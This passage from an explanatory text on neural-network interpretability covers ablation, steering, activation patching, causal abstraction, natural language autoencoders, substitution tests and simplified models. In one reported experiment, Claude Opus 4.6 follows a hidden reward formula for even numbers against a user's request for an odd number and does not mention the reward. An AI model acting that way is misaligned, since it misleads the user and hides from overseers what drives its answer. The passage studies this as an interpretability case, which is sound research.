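The choice of replacement value matters. Suppose a component's activation is 6 on French text and 5 on everything else. Later layers have never received a zero from it, so zeroing it might garble the output for reasons unrelated to French. Using the average disrupts later layers less, and a value from another input is one the component actually produces.

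An ablation should also have a specific effect. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) counts erasing the concept "dog" from an image-captioning network as a success if the network gets worse at captioning pictures of dogs and its other behaviour stays the same. If all its captions get worse, the ablation may have damaged something the network uses for captioning in general.

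Even a specific effect from ablation shows only that the network depends on the component, not how the network uses it. For example, if ablating a neuron stops a model from answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the neuron might have represented France or the fact that the question was about a capital.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes a property instead of a chosen component. It starts with a linear probe for the property, with weights $w$, and deletes the part of each activation vector that lies along $w$:

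$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w.$$

A new probe may still find the property in $h'$, so the procedure repeats until linear probes do no better than guessing. The network then continues from the stripped activations. If its behaviour stays the same, it probably didn't need the linearly readable form of the property at that layer. If its behaviour changes, deleting the same number of random directions is a sensible control, because deleting any directions may do some harm.

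The deletion can remove too little, leaving a nonlinear trace of the property that later layers may be able to use. It can also remove too much, because the deleted directions may carry related information, such as whether the text contains accented letters.

### Steering

Steering pushes an activation in a chosen direction $v$ and checks whether the output moves as the label predicts:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

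If $v$ represents French, a positive $\alpha$ should make French replies more common. This prediction is more specific than "something will change", so confirming it is better evidence for the label.

However, steering can push activations to values that no input would produce. Suppose a component has an activation of 3 on every possible input, and raising it to 10 makes the model write about dogs. Changing the component can then make the model write about dogs, but the component cannot be how the network represents them, because its activation is the same whether or not the input contains a dog. Geiger and colleagues conclude that steering can show how to control a network without showing how the network reasons.

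### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the component's activation. They then run the network on another input, the base, replacing the component's activation with the recorded one. If the label is right, the output should change as though only the labelled property of the base had changed.

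In the constant-activation example, a swap would change nothing, because the component has the same value on the source and base inputs. A component therefore passes a swap test only if its ordinary variation affects the network's output.

Šekrst and Geld recount a 2025 experiment with similar logic, in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento".

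Suppressing the Texas feature alone could have shown only that the model needed it. The answer "Sacramento" also suggests that the model first works out the state and then looks up its capital. The features came from a replacement model trained to imitate Claude, but the effect appeared in Claude's own output.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

One successful swap is weak evidence, so researchers usually test many and count the successes. To identify a success, they need an explicit hypothesis about what each swap should do. In causal abstraction, the hypothesis is a small algorithm whose variables a person can understand, together with an alignment that maps each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always have matching effects.

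Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm computes $v_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $v_2$, whether the second does, and then checks whether $v_1 = v_2$. They built a small network by hand in which four neurons stand for $v_1$ and another four for $v_2$. With three shapes there are $3^4 = 81$ inputs and $81^2 = 6{,}561$ combinations of a base and a source. The network and the algorithm gave the same output for every combination when either variable was swapped, and also when both were swapped at once from separate sources.

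Trained networks rarely agree this well. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{(b,s)}\left[N_{a\leftarrow a(s)}(b) = A_{v\leftarrow v(s)}(b)\right].$$

Here $N_{a\leftarrow a(s)}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ when component $a$ is set to the value it has on source $s$, and $A_{v\leftarrow v(s)}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ when variable $v$ is set to the value it has on $s$.

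Someone might propose that a component of a trained network stands for $v_1$. In the table below, the letters represent shapes, and the network's outputs are invented.

| Base | Source | Output before swap | Algorithm after swap | Network after swap | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA, AB | BA, AA | false | true | true | yes |
| AA, BB | AB, AA | true | false | false | yes |
| AB, CC | CC, AB | false | true | false | no |
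| AB, BC | AC, BB | true | true | true | yes |

In the first row, the base's first pair matches and its second doesn't. The source's first pair doesn't match, so after the swap neither pair counts as matching and the answer becomes "true". The network's output agrees with the expected answer on three of the four swaps, which gives an IIA of 0.75.

The last swap tests very little, because $v_1$ is "false" in both inputs and the swap should change nothing. A component with no effect would pass it and score 0.25 on this table. If half of all swaps left $v_1$ unchanged, such a component would score 0.5. A reported IIA should therefore include this baseline score for comparison, or count only swaps that should change the answer.

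IIA is one measure of approximate causal abstraction. The general definition from Geiger and colleagues leaves three choices open: how to compare the states of the network and the algorithm, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the results into one number. IIA compares only the final outputs, scores each comparison as right or wrong, and averages the scores. These choices closely resemble those used to define a surrogate's risk, with interventions taking the place of questions. A safety case might instead use the worst result, or test only the inputs where a mistake would cause serious harm.

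Often no single neuron represents a variable, so distributed alignment search looks for a set of directions that does. It keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a rotation of the activation vector so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts. Because the search trains on the results of swaps, the final interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) must be measured on inputs the search didn't use.

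### Where a hypothesis works

An IIA of 0.75 could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere or that it is right for some inputs and useless for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate the two cases in four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a component or set of directions that fits the hypothesis reasonably well.
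3. Link two inputs if swapping in either direction gives the predicted output, and search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs have a link.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 that they had trained to compute $(o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3$, where each $o$ is a comparison between two tokens. The hypothesis was that one place in layer 7 holds the final answer, and its IIA was about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, one where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was always false and one where it was always true. Swaps worked within each group and mostly failed between them.

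We would see this if the place held only $o_3$. When "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false, the final answer is $o_3$, so the two hypotheses make the same predictions. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, a place that holds only $o_3$ would pass 81% of the swaps, close to the observed figure.

Repeating the procedure on "$o_1$ and $o_2$" showed that $o_1$ was a separate step. The result also distinguished the network's method from "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)". The two methods give the same answer on every input, so no test of the network's ordinary outputs could have told them apart.

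A second experiment tested whether Gemma 2 2B, given a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", answers "Who filled a cup?" by first finding the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs had a link. The hypothesis worked for the first three statements and the last one, but failed for those in between. A classifier that used only the position picked out a group of new inputs with an IIA of 0.90, and one that used SAE features raised this to 0.98.

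In the third case, the hypothesis was that certain directions in Llama 3.1 8B hold the language spoken in a city, separately from its country or time zone. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the language as English, so a swap that did nothing would also pass. *Bucketing the Good Apples* reports that swaps between languages mostly failed, so the evidence that these directions hold the language at all is weak.

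The method needs a starting task and hypothesis, and most of the hypotheses tested had only one variable. It also selects the groups based on their results, so the classifier's performance on new inputs is the more reliable evidence.

### Descriptions of what a component does to the output

Most automatic labels describe the inputs that activate a component, but these can differ from what the component contributes to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on text about bidding and business competition and makes words for "war" more likely in the output. Together, these suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "bidding war" and "trade war", which neither its inputs nor its effect on the output would reveal alone.

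They propose two ways to describe the output side. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction $v$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token:

$$s = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v).$$

A language model then reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and describes what they have in common. Vocabulary projection is calculated from the weights alone, with one matrix multiplication and no input text, but it ignores any effect the feature has through later layers. The other method, token change, is an intervention. It fixes the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 random passages, and records which tokens' scores change the most.

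Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether each description fitted the feature's inputs and its effect on outputs. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For outputs, the model under study wrote text with the feature amplified and with each of two random features amplified. A judge then had to pick the text that fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

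| Description based on | Gemma 2 2B SAE features, input / output | Llama 3.1 8B SAE features, input / output | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most active inputs | 56.6% / 49.2% | 30.3% / 71.8% | 85.6% / 36.9% |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1% / 56.5% | 18.2% / 64.2% | 71.2% / 45.8% |
| Token change | 44.7% / 54.9% | 21.4% / 72.0% | 74.0% / 43.8% |
| All three, one new description | 66.6% / 64.9% | 36.0% / 71.2% | 86.2% / 41.8% |
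| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7% / 66.9% | 28.5% / 75.4% | 84.9% / 44.6% |

For the neurons, descriptions based on the most active inputs did well on the input test but barely better than guessing on the output test, so they would have been little help to a reader who wanted to steer the model. Output-based descriptions did better on the output test for these neurons and for Gemma's features, but had no clear advantage for Llama's features.

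Combining the sources usually helped. On Gemma's features, a description written from all the evidence beat each single method by at least eight percentage points on both tests. For neurons, though, vocabulary projection alone did as well as any combination on the output test. That test is noisy, and it works by steering, so a pass shows what the feature can make the model write, which may not be what the feature normally does.

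A manual comparison supports the idea that the two kinds of description complement each other. Among 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the input-based and output-based descriptions were similar for 41. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output-based description was more general than the input-based one. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

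Output-based descriptions can also suggest inputs for "dead" features, which no text in a dataset had activated. With these descriptions, Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. But both methods rely on the model's vocabulary, so they may work poorly for features that are hard to describe in words, such as a token's position.

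### Identifying a state without describing its role

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe a whole activation vector and are trained to produce descriptions from which a second model can rebuild it. Šekrst and Geld argue that rewarding accurate reconstruction cannot verify whether a description is right about the vector's role. In their example, a description says both that the vector responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that it represents the model's decision to break bad news gently.

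The first part of the summary identifies the activation, and the second describes what it does. If the first part is enough to rebuild the vector, deleting the second does not lower the score. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only if it changes the rebuilt vector, so a false claim that barely changes the vector will score about as well as the true one. An intervention could distinguish the two claims, because they imply different changes in the model's replies.

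One objection is that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones on average, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found by deleting claims one at a time. Šekrst and Geld answer that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the result doesn't show whether the same is true of claims about the state's role. They add that false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the score depends on closeness to the activation and not on truth.

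A better objection comes from experiments that did test descriptions by intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The NLA's description at the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and rebuilt an activation from each version. The difference between the two, $\Delta$, gave a steering direction:

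$$h' = h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

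Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the steering may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The experimenters changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the resulting difference at a single token of the prompt. This made odd answers more common, and steering with a random direction of the same kind had a smaller effect.

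Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the situation that influenced the model's choice of number. They also report that small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and that the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the state is causally connected to the choice but propose a weaker reading. The steering direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers are penalised. The state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, and steering would have the same effect in all three cases. They also point out that the evidence comes from the model's behaviour after steering, not from the reconstruction score.

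I think this reply succeeds against the stronger claim about belief. The experiments show that the second model can turn an edited sentence into an activation with roughly the intended effect. This ability is probably related to reading the original activation correctly, but it isn't the same. A useful test would be to add the "penalty" direction to a prompt with no reward formula. If the model still avoided even numbers, the direction would be supplying an instruction of its own, whether or not the original state contained a belief about rewards.

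NLAs can still be useful despite this argument, and Šekrst and Geld suggest using the same editing technique as a routine check. If editing a claim about the state's role leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the score does not support that claim, and the report should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and judge the claim by what the model does. Šekrst and Geld also suggest listing identifying and characterising claims separately, so that readers can see which ones the score could support.

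### How interventions mislead

An intervention can miss a component that matters. Suppose two components, $a$ and $b$, are both active on French text, and the network replies in French if either is active. Setting either one to zero changes nothing, because the other is enough. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, but setting both to zero stops the French replies.

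Swaps reveal more here when they are done in both directions. Moving $a$'s value from a French text into an English one makes the network reply in French, but the reverse swap has no effect. Testing only one direction would therefore suggest either complete success or complete failure, depending on which one was tested.

An intervention can also create a causal role that the component doesn't normally have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described one way for this to happen in 2023, which they called an interpretability illusion for subspace activation patching. A small invented network shows the mechanism. One component, $a_1$, equals 1 on French text and 0 otherwise, but nothing reads it. Another, $a_2$, is always 0, although later layers would respond if it changed. The information about French really travels through a third component, $b$, elsewhere in the network, and the reply is in French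 if

$$b + 3a_2 > \tfrac12.$$

Swapping $a_1$ alone has no effect, and neither does swapping $a_2$, which is always 0. We next swap only the activation's component along $(1,1)$, the diagonal direction between the two.

| Base | Source | $(a_1, a_2)$ after swap | $b + 3a_2$ | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | French |
| French | English | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | English |

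Every swap now has the predicted effect, so this direction has a perfect IIA, although the network uses neither component to choose its ordinary replies. The swap uses the information in $a_1$ to move $a_2$ to values it never takes without the swap. Swapping the parts of the direction separately would expose the problem, as would comparing the patched activations with ordinary ones. Researchers disagree about whether such cases should count as illusions, and Wu and colleagues published a reply to the argument in 2024.

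A network can also appear to implement an algorithm only because the alignment between them is too flexible. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof needs a few further assumptions, mainly that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can still lead to every possible output.

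The proof relies on the fact that if an activation identifies the input exactly, a flexible enough alignment function can compute the algorithm's output after a swap and return an activation that makes the network produce that output. The alignment function then does the algorithm's computation, and the network only outputs the result.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such alignments and measured IIA on held-out inputs. On a version of the task with two pairs, a flexible alignment reached over 80% IIA on a small network with random weights. On another task, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm for this task stores the order in which the two names appear. With flexible alignments, this algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size perfectly, though none could do the task.

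In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the scores of linear alignments rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task and came close to perfect only once training had finished, while the most flexible alignment scored nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training began.

The theorem shows only that a perfect alignment exists, not that anybody could learn it from limited data. The experiments suggest that the need to learn it is a weak safeguard, at least for simple tasks. Restricting alignments to linear ones works better, but a correct hypothesis will get a low score if the network doesn't store the variable linearly. The same trade-off arose with probes, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to settle it. In practice, researchers can report the simplest alignment that works, along with the IIA that an equally flexible alignment reaches on a copy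 of the network with random weights.

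## Measuring what the summary leaves out

A summary can be right about a component's causal role and still omit most of what the component does. If a neuron responds to both pets and legal text, swapping its activation between texts about dogs and texts about cars may confirm the label "pets", but it doesn't test the neuron's response to legal text. To measure how much a summary omits, researchers replace the component with a simplified version based on the summary, run the rest of the network as usual, and see how much the output changes.

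### Substitution tests

For an SAE at one layer of a language model, the test has three steps:

1. Run the network on ordinary text and record the activation $h$ at that layer.
2. Replace $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$, and let the later layers continue from there.
3. Compare the resulting predictions with those of the unmodified network.

The simplest comparison is the increase in loss, where the loss is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. Another is how often the two versions have the same most probable token. A third is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions,

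$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where $p(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $q(t)$ is its probability after the substitution. KL divergence can reveal changes that the loss hides. If the substitution makes the right token more likely in some places and less likely in others, the average loss may stay the same, but the divergence will not be zero.

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a web page about an SAE with 16,384 features, gives a typical set of results. The SAE explains 75% of the variance at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Substituting its reconstruction raises the loss from 2.94 to 3.05, and removing the layer's activations altogether raises it to 12.44. The page combines these figures into a score of 0.99:

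$$\frac{12.44-3.05}{12.44-2.94} = 0.99.$$

This score makes the SAE look better than it is because the baseline is so bad. A loss of 12.44 is about what the model would get by guessing uniformly among its 256,000 tokens, so almost any reconstruction would beat it easily. If the SAE had raised the loss ten times as much, the score would still have been 0.88, even though the model would then have given the right token only about a third of its original probability on average.

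*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposes a more demanding scale, the training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. With a 16-million-feature SAE in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a seemingly small increase in loss can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute. The same SAE can therefore look nearly perfect on one scale and quite poor on the other, and a reader needs the raw losses to tell which impression is fairer.

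### Variance and behaviour

Researchers often report only how well a reconstruction matches the activations, usually as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). Measuring FVE takes less compute than a substitution test, but it gives more weight to large variations in an activation, and small variations may affect the output more.

Suppose an activation consists of two independent signals centred on zero, $s_1$ with variance 100 and $s_2$ with variance 1. The network answers "yes" if $s_2$ is positive and "no" otherwise, and each answer is right half the time.

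| Signal kept | Variance explained | Answers preserved |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 100/101, or 99% | 50%, the same as guessing |
| $s_2$ | 1/101, or 1% | 100% |

Anyone choosing a simplification by explained variance would keep the useless signal. Natural language autoencoders reach a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.6 to 0.8, and this measure has the same limitation.

Real networks are less extreme. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that reconstruction error and the increase in loss followed a regular power law when only the size of the SAE varied and the number of active features stayed fixed. Explained variance can therefore be a reasonable guide when comparing SAEs of one design, but it is less reliable when comparing different kinds of simplification.

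A recent example involves transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input (*Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*). Training minimises the squared error of that prediction. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tried a much simpler substitute. They kept only an MLP's most active neurons at each token (they suggest about 50) and passed the result through one learned linear map. On Gemma 3 4B, this gave a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but left substantially more variance unexplained. Adding terms to the linear map explained more variance without lowering the divergence.

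Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. However, they trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence, while ordinary transcoder training rewards only reconstruction, and this difference may account for part of the neurons' advantage. It less easily explains the extra terms or how the features respond to small changes in the input. Many transcoder features closely match a single neuron, and these respond much as the real MLP does, while the other features mostly don't.

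The better substitute isn't necessarily easier to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for components that detect particular two-word phrases and checked the text that activated each component most strongly. The transcoder feature was active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was.

The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs, since later layers can amplify it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, substituted SAE reconstructions at different layers of Llama 3 8B, one layer at a time:

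| Layer | KL divergence, bits | Same most probable token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.1 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 7.7 | 14.7% |
| 20 | 3.9 | 36.2% |
| 30 | 1.1 | 67.0% |

They then followed the errors through the network block by block. Errors from layers 4 and 8 grew severely within one or two blocks, while those from layers 24 and above hardly grew. The late reconstructions were also more accurate to begin with, so the shorter path to the output was only part of their advantage. The layer mattered much less in GPT-2.

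The early-layer figures probably understate how good these SAEs are. To compare all the models in the same way, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 largest feature values at each token, even if the SAE didn't normally do this.

### Putting text labels in place of the encoder

An SAE substitution tests the directions that the SAE learned, not the labels people give them. EleutherAI tested the labels. If a language model could accurately simulate every feature from its label, its predictions could replace the SAE's encoder, and the decoder would turn them into an activation vector for the network to use.

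In preliminary experiments, this "almost completely destroys the performance of the model". EleutherAI therefore split the task into three parts: recognising the active features, recognising the inactive ones, and predicting how active each feature is.

For the first part, Llama 3.1 8B read 32-token passages and used the labels to predict which features were active on the last token. It identified 42% of the active features when the labels came from examples across each feature's whole range of activation, and 34% when they came only from the strongest examples. Using the larger Llama 3.1 70B raised the 42% to 44%. Giving the smaller model each label's score from earlier tests helped more, raising the figure to as much as 58%.

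Missing half of the active features does not necessarily ruin the result. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only the most active 20% of features gave a KL divergence of the same order of magnitude as keeping them all. The language model also identified strongly active features more often than weak ones. But when it missed some of the strongest, the divergence could exceed 10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), even if it found more than half of the active features.

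The inactive features are a bigger problem because there are so many of them. The SAE has about 131,000 features, of which about 50 are active on any token.

| Inactive features recognised | Features wrongly marked as active |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 13,000 |
| 99.9% | about 130 |
| 99.99% | about 13 |

The labels scored about 90%, so the few dozen features that the model identified correctly would have been lost among thousands of mistakes. Requiring more confidence before calling a feature active didn't solve this. With a cut-off of 99.9%, about 170 features remained, and they included a truly active one only about 1% of the time.

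The third part also went badly. Even when EleutherAI supplied the list of active features, the predicted strengths correlated only weakly with the real ones (0.16 to 0.21).

The labels were still informative, with an AUC of about 0.82, and features whose labels had scored well in earlier tests were also easier to recognise here. A label can be good enough for finding relevant features but far too imprecise to run a network on. The experiment used language models that are now old, and a stronger reader might do better, but no reader can recover details that a label omits.

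### Replacement models and their errors

Tracing a whole computation requires replacing more than one layer. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Circuit Tracing* builds a replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for all of a language model's MLPs and leaving the attention components unchanged. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

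How well such models imitate the original depends greatly on the text. Barez and colleagues report that a cross-layer replacement model had the same most probable next token as the original on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large, varied text collection. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from a narrow set of memory tasks. The models and transcoders also differ, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap, but a match rate measured on narrow tasks is still poor evidence of how well a replacement imitates the original on general text.

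Image generators can tolerate more error, at least to the eye. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs that it studied in the image generator FLUX.1 and applied no corrections. The new images kept the composition, object positions and style of the originals, but lost textures, small objects and sharp edges. Such replacements might be accurate enough to explain why an image contains a horse, but probably not to explain the pattern on its saddle.

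Researchers usually handle the remainder by adding it back. For one fixed prompt, they calculate the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version, and insert it as an "error node" at every layer and token. Shi and colleagues explain that when the attention patterns are also held fixed, the result reproduces the original model exactly on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the features explain anything. The error nodes have no labels, and their values are correct only for the prompt they came from.

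It is more useful to measure how much of the computation passes through the features. In a graph that shows how features influence one another, the completeness score is roughly the share of each node's input that comes from features or input tokens rather than errors. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only whole paths from input to output that avoid error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a completeness of 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with 70% to 80% of the variance explained. The replacement score is lower because small gaps accumulate along a path. If 95% of the input at each of four steps comes from features, only about $0.95^4 = 81\%$ of the influence travels through features all the way.

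Smaller circuits leave out more. Shi and colleagues describe work in which the circuits of SAE features that researchers actually interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance when every component is set to its average value. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the readable features could not work without these uninterpreted nodes.

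*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of an SAE's error vector, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The unpredictable half seemed to contain fewer features that a larger SAE might still learn, but it accounted for a proportional part of the increase in loss, so it was not harmless noise.

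A different approach is to design the remainder into the network from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, a language model that adds up three kinds of contribution just before its output. The score of a token $y$ is

$$\ell_y = \ell_y^{\text{known}} + \ell_y^{\text{unknown}} + \ell_y^{\text{residual}}.$$

Steerling-8B splits each prediction into a term from a library of over 33,000 named concepts, a term from learned concepts without names, and a term for whatever the concepts miss. The sum is exact for every input, so a reader can see what share of a prediction has a readable explanation. The model's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. But the decomposition covers only the last step, and how the earlier layers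 determine which concepts apply is as hard to read as in any other transformer.

### Simplified models on new inputs

All these measurements apply only to the inputs tested. A simplification may match the network closely on those inputs and fail on others, even where the network still works. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with small transformers trained on strings of balanced brackets.

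The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The model had to predict closing brackets whose opening brackets were at least ten positions back. Friedman and colleagues divided the test strings by how they differed from the training strings. For example, if the training strings were nested at most two deep and included `([])`, `{()}` would have a familiar structure, `([]{})` might have a new one, and `([{}])` would be too deep. The real model was perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on strings deeper than any in training.

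The model had two layers, with one attention head each. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position, compares it with a key vector from every earlier position, and takes most of its information from the positions that match best. The first layer seemed to compute each bracket's nesting depth. The second used this depth to find the most recent bracket that was still open.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways:

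- **Projection.** They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, found the directions that captured most of their variation, and discarded everything outside the first few.
- **Clustering.** They sorted the same keys and queries into groups, and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- **One-hot attention.** They made the head attend only to its best match, with no weight on any other position. This method requires no data.

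With just four dimensions, the projected model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On new structures, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost all correct. Simplifying the model by clustering led to the same problem. Someone who studied only the simplified models would have concluded that the network could not handle new structures.

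One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original network on familiar and new structures but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. The original head often gave the right bracket the most weight but also gave some to others, which could make the answer wrong. One-hot attention removed the weight on the other brackets, so it didn't reproduce this weakness of the network.

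The errors suggest that the projections lost finer information about bracket depth. One of the main directions recorded whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which is often enough. In `([{}]`, however, the next bracket should close the `(` at depth 1, and a head with only odd-or-even information could confuse it with the more recent `{` at depth 3. Both the original and an eight-dimensional version were sometimes off by two levels, but the eight-dimensional version also failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases that the original got right. The finer information apparently varied too little to survive the projection, like $s_2$ in the earlier example.

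In a second experiment, somewhat larger models learned to predict the next character of Java code. Projected versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but agreement was no lower on more deeply nested Java. Friedman and colleagues suggest that this is because brackets in real code come with other clues. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest for tasks that need precision, such as repeating a name from earlier in a function. When one head was simplified, the model agreed with the original on 75% of such names in Java and on as few as 61% in the other languages.

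Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the projection to more varied data might help. It wouldn't help with information that varies too little in the data to be among the first few directions. Their models were small, and they simplified one head at a time, so the experiments can't show how large the gap would be for a frontier model.

Later work found that a component's importance can also change with the inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to recognise balanced brackets. The training data fitted two rules, so a model could learn to check that the brackets were properly nested or only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing ones. Strings such as `())(`, which have equal numbers but bad nesting, showed which rule each model had learned.

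When Li and colleagues made every head attend evenly to all earlier positions, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. The same change often had a large effect on the new strings, and the two effects correlated weakly across models (0.24). A substitution test on familiar strings would therefore have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Some models judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. That rule would have failed on many of the familiar strings, so tests on familiar data did not reveal it.

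Descriptions of single heads were fragile too. One type of head consistently followed the nesting on familiar strings, but a quarter of these heads switched to different positions on new ones. Li and colleagues still predicted a model's rule fairly well from its attention patterns on familiar strings, because models with heads that tracked nesting usually followed the nesting rule. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) likewise uses mechanisms found on familiar inputs to predict whether a language model will be right on new ones. A description of how a network solves a task can therefore remain useful even when the description of one component does not.

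Reconstruction error can help detect inputs that differ from an SAE's training data. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) applied an SAE to a set of bird photographs on which it had not been trained. The unexplained variance was 1.93 times the total variance, so always guessing the mean would have given a lower error. Steering with the SAE's features also made an image classifier less accurate, but switching off the steering whenever the error was high avoided most of that loss. Checking the error takes little compute and needs no labels, but it would miss the loss of an important signal that varies little.

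A stronger check is to choose new inputs on which the proposed mechanism should still work but the likely shortcuts should fail, as *Position* (2026) recommends. For brackets, deeply nested strings meet this condition. Such inputs are harder to find for a language model because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts.

### Matching the network but missing its advantage

A surrogate can also match a network's outputs closely but perform much worse at the task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model to the network's predictions and another directly to the costs. The first model, the surrogate, explained 92% of the variance in the network's predictions.

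| Model | Variance in real costs explained |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 87% |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | 78% |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 67% |

The network outperformed the ordinary linear model by nine percentage points, about the same size as the surrogate's 8% disagreement with the network. A surrogate with 92% agreement can therefore miss the whole improvement that justified using the network.

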